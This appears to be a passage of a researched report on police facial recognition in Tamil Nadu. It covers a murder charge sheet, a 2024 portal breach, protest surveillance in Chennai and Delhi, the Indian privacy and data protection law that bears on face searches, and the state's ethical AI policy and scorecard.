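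The charge sheet followed on 28 November and ran to more than 1,000 pages, with about 290 documents and 64 other pieces of evidence. The News Minute counted 217 witness statements and DT Next 127, so one of them probably swapped two digits. The accusations included murder and offences under the law against atrocities on Dalits and tribal people. Neither outlet mentioned a face search in its report on the charges.

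A charge sheet contains what investigators believe they can prove, and a court still has to decide. There seems to have been no verdict by March 2026, when ThePrint mentioned the case but reported none. The post-mortem contradicts the first police explanation, and the investigators believed that six men had committed murder, but neither establishes that a face search caused the death.

### The 2024 breach

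On 3 May 2024 a hacker or group using the name Valerie broke into the state system's web portal and offered data from it for sale at $2 to $3. FalconFeeds.io, a company that monitors such sales, found more than 800,000 lines of data. The News Minute reported that the data included case numbers and dates, details of the people involved, addresses, and officers' contact details.

The number of people affected is uncertain. The usual figure is about 50,000, which The News Minute describes as including accused people, convicts and police. But it also says the portal held the addresses and phone numbers of 50,000 officers, and one of the leaked files had 55,000 lines about police personnel. The figure may therefore refer mostly to police. Excluding that file and another with 2,700 lines about police stations, the leaked data has some 742,000 lines. If most of these are case records, the breach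 could have exposed far more than 50,000 members of the public, although one person or case may take up many lines.

The hacker posted one search result, from a search by a constable at Chennai's Basin Bridge station, according to DT Next's *Tamil Nadu police’s facial recognition software portal breached*. The result showed the 20 closest matches, so the candidate list was probably still as long as it had been at the launch. There is no evidence that the hacker copied all of the portal's 60 lakh records or took the photographs in bulk.

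Accounts also differ on how the hacker got in. BeyondMachines' *Facial Recognition Software of Tamil Nadu Police hacked, data offered for sale* mentions both a sub-inspector's login and an administrator's password. Both could be true if the sub-inspector had an administrator account. Police said that someone had compromised an administrator's password, that they had shut down the account, and that an intruder could see only the portal's front end, not the main server.

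Access to the front end could still cause harm, because officers use it to look people up. BeyondMachines says the account could run searches and create new users, and that the hacker could submit a person's photograph to check whether they had been involved in a criminal case. An employer or a political rival might pay for such a search. The owner of FalconFeeds.io told reporters that criminals could also phone the families of accused people, claim to be from a named police station, quote real case details and demand money. No victim of such a call is known.

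A police face search app in the state had leaked data before. In 2019 two security researchers found an exposed database belonging to CopsEye, an app made by a Madurai startup. The city's police had used CopsEye before their 2020 app. The database contained mug shots, passwords and information about officers, Biometric Update reported. The company said the photographs and names came from a test set.

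### Searches at protests

Critics also fear that police will use face search to identify protesters. Srinivas Kodali, an independent researcher, told Citizen Matters that this could deter people from assembling. In Chennai the fear dates to the protests against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, a 2019 law that eased the path to citizenship for migrants of several religions but not for Muslims. Babu said a police officer was seen filming protesters as they waited for a bus. Some of the city's police stations had FaceTagr at the time, but Babu said it was never proven that police ran the footage through the software.

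People were worried by events in Delhi. According to Marda, newspapers reported in December 2019 that police there were using facial recognition to pick out "habitual protestors". Delhi Police have since used it on a much larger scale. The OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they identified over 2,500 people with criminal records at protests at Jantar Mantar, the capital's usual protest site.

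OECD's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition System Misidentifies Jailed Individuals at Protest* (2026) reports that at least 25 of the people whom the Delhi system placed at those protests were in jail at the time, as police, prison and court records confirmed. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because few people have prison records to prove that they were somewhere else. Tamil Nadu uses different software, so these errors are weak evidence of its accuracy, but they show what can happen when an Indian police force uses face search on protesters. The Tamil Nadu Police have also made plans for protest video software, but no confirmed case of face matching at a protest in the state is publicly known.

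## Whether the law and the state's AI policy permit it

In August 2017 nine judges of India's Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that the Constitution protects a right to privacy. The state can still intrude on it, but only under certain conditions. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine, required a law that allows the intrusion, a legitimate aim, and means proportionate to that aim. Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul also required safeguards against abuse. Under the Court's 2018 judgment on the Aadhaar identity system, a measure is proportionate only if it can achieve its aim, no less intrusive measure would work equally well, and its benefit justifies the harm to the right.

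A court would probably treat a night patrol's scan of a passer-by as an intrusion on privacy and ask which law allows it. Police could argue that the scan does not intrude, because a constable has always been free to look at a face in the street and compare it with the faces he remembers. But he remembers perhaps a few dozen, while the phone compares the face with hundreds of thousands and brings up a case history. Chandrachud also wrote that people do not lose their privacy merely by being in a public place.

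### The powers police might rely on

Wankhede's answer was the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act, 2022, which lets police take "measurements", including photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, from people who have been convicted, arrested or held in preventive detention. It also covers people under a formal order to keep the peace or be of good behaviour. For anyone else, police need an order from a magistrate, who can give one only for an investigation or other legal proceeding. Being out late does not by itself bring a person under any of these provisions.

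The Act also affects the photographs already in the database. The National Crime Records Bureau, a central agency, can keep measurements for 75 years. But if a person with no earlier conviction is acquitted, discharged or released without trial, officials must destroy the record once any appeals are over, unless a court orders otherwise. Under the Act, police must go to a magistrate before they can demand a photograph from the "bad characters" in the database who have no case against them. The Act came into force in August 2022, ten months after the state system started, so police took many of the system's photographs under a narrower law of 1920.

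The other power police might cite is the power to arrest someone who refuses to identify himself. It was in section 42 of the old Code of Criminal Procedure and, since 1 July 2024, has been in section 39 of its replacement, the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023 (BNSS). It applies when someone commits a minor offence in front of an officer, or is accused of one, and then refuses to give a name and address or gives one that the officer has reason to think is false. The officer may arrest him to find out who he is and must release him on a bond once that is known. If police still don't know within 24 hours, they must take him to a magistrate. Walking home at midnight is not an offence, so police can't use this power against someone for doing it.

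Police can make a better argument by combining several laws. Section 168 of the BNSS makes it every officer's duty to prevent serious offences, and section 172 obliges people to follow an officer's lawful directions given for that purpose. The 2022 Act allows the national bureau to process photographs alongside crime records and share them with police forces, so police may search photographs they lawfully hold. The Act covers measurements that people have to give, and does not forbid an officer to photograph someone who is in plain view or doesn't object. On this reading, a patrol that takes a picture, searches the records and deletes the picture is doing ordinary preventive work.

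That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the Act bans these photographs, but it does not meet the requirement in *Puttaswamy* that a law permit the intrusion. A duty to prevent crime is too general to count as such a law, since it could justify almost any surveillance. Section 172 covers only directions that are already lawful. Parliament has also specified whose photographs police may demand and required them to go to a magistrate for anyone else's. That limit would mean little if the general duty let police photograph anyone. Ravikumar's point about people who don't object was that few would dare refuse a police officer.

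An operating procedure could not authorise face searches either. In *Kharak Singh* (1962), the Supreme Court stopped police in Uttar Pradesh from visiting a suspect's home at night because the regulations behind the visits were departmental instructions, not law. It let them keep watching his movements because it did not recognise a right to privacy, reasoning that *Puttaswamy* later overruled. Tamil Nadu's procedure for face searches was unpublished in 2022, and it is unclear whether police have released it since. Publishing it would let people check what officers may do, but the searches would still need a statute to authorise them.

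### Aim, necessity and proportionality

Finding wanted and missing people is a legitimate aim, and a face search can help, as the cases of Ravi and the runaway boy showed.

Random scans are harder to justify as necessary. A less intrusive rule would let officers search a face only when they have a reason to suspect the person, and require them to record that reason. Aravindan said Chennai's officers already had orders to photograph only suspicious people, so police can hardly call such a rule unworkable. Officers can also check a rider's identity without a scan, because the Motor Vehicles Act lets an officer in uniform demand a driving licence. A fugitive might carry a false licence, but that justifies scanning only the riders whose answers or papers raise doubts, as the constables did with the boy.

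To judge proportionality, a court would want to know how many people the police scan for each wanted person they find, and how often the software identifies the wrong person. The police have published neither figure. The state must justify the intrusion, so the missing figures should count against the police, although Indian courts have often accepted a government's account of what security requires.

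A random night scan therefore probably fails the test, most clearly because no law authorises it. A scan based on real suspicion is easier to defend as necessary and proportionate, but it also lacks legal authority unless police first have grounds to arrest the person. Searching with a photograph of an unidentified body has a much stronger legal basis, since the BNSS requires police to investigate unexplained deaths. Live camera matching is the hardest use to justify because it is designed to scan everyone.

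### What data protection law adds

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will place few limits on these searches. An organisation handling personal data normally needs consent or another ground listed in the Act. It must also tell people how it uses their data, and let them see and correct it. Section 17 lifts nearly all of these duties when the purpose is to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute an offence, and does not require the processing to be necessary. The central government can also exempt a state agency from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order.

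Police would still have to protect the data with reasonable security. The Act's rules, which the central government notified in November 2025, call for measures such as encryption, access controls and logs kept for at least a year. The penalty for inadequate security can reach Rs 250 crore. But under the exemption, police would not have to tell people that their data had been exposed in a leak like the one in 2024.

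Some searches, such as checking a passport applicant or tracing a missing adult, may fall outside the exemption because they are not obviously searches for an offence. Police would then need another ground under the Act, such as carrying out a function that the law gives them.

Most of the Act is not yet in force. Under the November 2025 timetable, the definitions and the provisions creating a Data Protection Board took effect at once, and those on consent managers (services through which people manage their permissions) followed a year later. The main duties, people's rights and the section 17 exemption start in May 2027, unless the government has since changed the date. As of December 2026, police are therefore not yet bound even by the Act's duty to keep personal data secure.

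One part that already applies amends the Right to Information Act to widen its exemption for personal information. This change should not stop police from releasing an operating procedure or a count of searches, since neither is personal information.

Even when the whole 2023 Act is in force, the exemption will only free police from certain duties, not give them a power to scan people. Singh argues in *Surveillance without statute* that India has no comprehensive law for facial recognition in public places, and the Act does not supply one.

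### The cases in Telangana and Delhi

No Indian court is known to have ruled on whether police may scan people in the street. The case most like Tamil Nadu's patrols is in neighbouring Telangana. During a Covid lockdown, Hyderabad police stopped the activist S.Q. Masood on his way home from work and told him to take off his mask. He refused, and they photographed him anyway, according to JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022). He wrote to the city's police chief, got no answer and sued in December 2021. The Star's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022) called his suit the first such case in India.

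Masood argued that Telangana's system was disproportionate mass surveillance, that the state had to show probable cause for using it, and that it lacked procedural safeguards, The Wire (2022) reported. The Telangana High Court asked the state to respond in January 2022. In January 2023 Anand, the Hyderabad commissioner, told the court that the system was entirely legal. He said police used it to check people moving in suspicious circumstances or suspected of an offence, and denied that they used it covertly or without consent, according to *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it* (Jha, 2023). The denial is hard to reconcile with Masood's account of refusing to remove his mask. Anand's reply is the latest publicly known stage of the case, and it is unclear whether the court has since ruled.

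The Delhi cases arose from student protests in July 2026 over leaked examination papers. Kava and Karunakaran reported that month on a public interest petition in the Delhi High Court about police surveillance at Jantar Mantar. According to *When the state never forgets* (Basu, 2026), the police had used live facial recognition mounted on mobile command vehicles. The petition's current stage is unclear.

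*MP Moves Supreme Court Against Police Use Of Facial Recognition Technology* (Bakshi, 2026) reported on 28 July that A.A. Rahim, a member of parliament from Kerala, had petitioned the Supreme Court directly. He argues that Delhi Police acted in a "complete legal vacuum" because neither their standing orders on protests nor the 2022 identification Act allows biometric surveillance of a crowd. He wants the Court to stop indiscriminate scanning at peaceful gatherings until Parliament passes a law on it. He also wants police to disclose their technology, databases and suppliers, and to give people a way to see and delete their data.

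According to The Pioneer's *SC agrees to hear plea on facial recognition at Jantar Mantar* (2026), the petition also cites an RTI reply in which Delhi Police confirmed that they had done no privacy impact assessment. The petition alleges that the police had earlier described the technology as a tool for tracing missing people and identifying the dead. If so, its use spread much as FaceTagr's did in Chennai, from missing children to criminal suspects.

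On 13 August the Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition with earlier ones on the subject. Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that five days later Delhi Police told the Court they had used the technology only to find people with criminal records, and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July. That account covers only the people who were matched. To find them, the software also had to scan the faces of protesters who had no record. Tamil Nadu's police make a similar defence when they say they do not keep pictures of the people they scan.

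The Court then decided to consider claims of excessive police force before examining facial recognition, Chennaionline's *Supreme Court Reviews Facial Recognition Use in Protests* (2026) reported on 19 August. It is unclear whether the Court has begun examining facial recognition.

A Supreme Court ruling would bind every court in India, but its effect on Tamil Nadu would depend on the reasoning. If the judges hold that police need a specific statute before they match anyone's face, night patrols in Chennai would have to stop matching faces until there was one. A ruling limited to peaceful assemblies would not affect the patrols. If the Court accepts that searching for known criminals is lawful, Tamil Nadu's police would have their best legal authority yet. A decision from the Telangana or Delhi High Court could persuade judges in Chennai but would not bind them.

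Tamil Nadu's legislature could regulate police facial recognition without waiting for Parliament, because the Constitution makes policing a state subject. A state law could set out who may run searches, on whom, and for what reasons.

It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the state system in the Madras High Court, Tamil Nadu's highest court. But that court has applied *Puttaswamy* strictly to another form of surveillance. In July 2025, in *P. Kishore*, it set aside an order allowing investigators to tap a company executive's phone in a bribery case. The telegraph law allowed tapping only in a public emergency or in the interest of public safety, and the court refused to extend those terms to ordinary crime. A judge who took the same approach to face searches would be unlikely to find that a general duty to prevent offences gives police the power to scan passers-by.

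### The state's ethical AI policy

Tamil Nadu also has its own standards. The state government approved the Tamil Nadu Information Technology Department's *Tamil Nadu Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence Policy 2020* (2020) on 18 September 2020, a year before it launched the state system. The policy applies to bodies set up under central or state law that the state government owns or controls, which on a natural reading includes the police, and it refers several times to law enforcement. The policy probably does not bind C-DAC directly, because C-DAC belongs to the central government, but it does bind a state body that buys or deploys C-DAC's software.

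The policy is a government order, not a statute. It cites no Act as its basis and sets no penalty for breaches. Procuring agencies "would have to follow" its guidelines, but departments are only "requested" to consult the Tamil Nadu e-Governance Agency (TNeGA), the state's digital services body, before they buy an AI system. A committee under the chief secretary, the state's most senior civil servant, is supposed to monitor compliance. Someone whom police scanned in breach of the policy could complain or cite it in court, but would find it hard to win on that ground alone. The policy also cannot supply the legal authority that *Puttaswamy* requires.

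Its first tool, the TAM-DEF framework, lists six problems for officials to consider before they roll out any AI system to the public. Officials should ask whether anyone can explain and check the system's decisions, who is legally accountable for them, and how someone might abuse the system. They should also consider whether the system will leave behind people with little internet access or poor data, whether it respects privacy and human values, and whether it treats people fairly.

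The DEEP-MAX scorecard turns these concerns into seven scores for diversity, equity, ethics, privacy, misuse protection, auditability, and how well the system works across regions and societies, especially disadvantaged ones. Initially, each score is 1 if the system meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. TNeGA was to develop a scale from 0 to 10 later, with standard test data for each score. Departments can ignore a criterion that is irrelevant to the use. The policy requires a "satisfactory" result but sets no pass mark, so a system that scores five out of seven might pass or fail depending on who decides.

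The policy suggests updating the scores at least every six months because software can change. The scores were to be stored on a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter secretly) that anyone could view. Until the blockchain was ready, TNeGA was to find another way to store them.

The policy uses police facial recognition as an example of a system open to abuse, warning that software for catching dangerous criminals "can be easily tweaked for unscrupulous use". It proposes a tamperproof record of every change to the database of criminals' photographs. This would help reveal who had added an activist's picture to a watchlist, but it would not stop a constable from scanning an activist in the street, because a scan does not change the database.

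The Tamil Nadu Information Technology and Digital Services Department's 2024 order, *Formulation of Tamil Nadu Artificial Intelligence Mission Document*, set up a body to promote AI and promised guidelines on bias, transparency, accountability and privacy. The attached plan also proposed using past crime data to predict where police should patrol, which could repeat the bias that Babu describes in police records. In August 2026 the new government said it would keep TAM-DEF and DEEP-MAX for assessing AI systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TN Pushes AI, Digital Governance And High-Speed Connectivity*. It also plans to turn the AI mission into a not-for-profit company whose work will include AI governance, according to DT Next's *AI Vision company to commercialise Tamil Nadu's AI assets*.

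### How the state system measures up

Chennai police adopted FaceTagr three years before the policy, but any use after September 2020 arguably required a score, because the policy also covers systems already in service. The state system came a year after the policy and should have gone through the full assessment. It is unclear whether TNeGA or the police carried one out, or whether anyone published the result. They may have done so and kept the scores internal.

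The table applies the main criteria to what is publicly known. It lists audit and transparency separately, though the scorecard combines them, and adds accountability from TAM-DEF.

| Criterion | Public evidence on the state system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The SCRB is responsible for it, and an officer judges each candidate list | Met on paper |
| Diversity | No known test results by sex or skin tone | Unknown |
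| Equity and fairness | Records include people with no case against them; no known breakdown by caste or religion | Unknown |
| Ethics | People stopped in 2022 said officers gave no reason; police later promised to explain | Unknown |
| Privacy and data protection | An intruder obtained data through the portal in 2024 | Unmet in 2024 |
| Misuse protection | Officers log in, but it is unclear whether they must enter a reason for a search | Unknown |
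| Audit | One leaked search result could be traced to a constable's station | Unknown |
| Transparency | No known public error rate or count of searches | Unmet |
| Regions and societies | No known results by district or community | Unknown |

Fairness is probably the most doubtful of the unknowns. Under the policy, designers should avoid "social profiling", especially in law enforcement, and a database that includes people whom officers merely regard as bad characters seems to encourage it. The evidence on auditing is more encouraging. If a leaked result can be traced to a constable at Basin Bridge, the portal probably keeps some record of who searches. An auditor could use that record to count searches and look for officers who scan people without good reason.

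The August 2026 announcement went further than the original policy. It promised people affected by an AI-assisted government decision the right to know that officials had used AI, to get a written explanation in Tamil or English, and to ask a designated officer to review the decision. If this covers police, a man held overnight because of a false match could demand a written explanation. The announcement did not mention police, and it is unclear whether a constable's decision to detain someone after a face search would count as an AI-assisted government decision.
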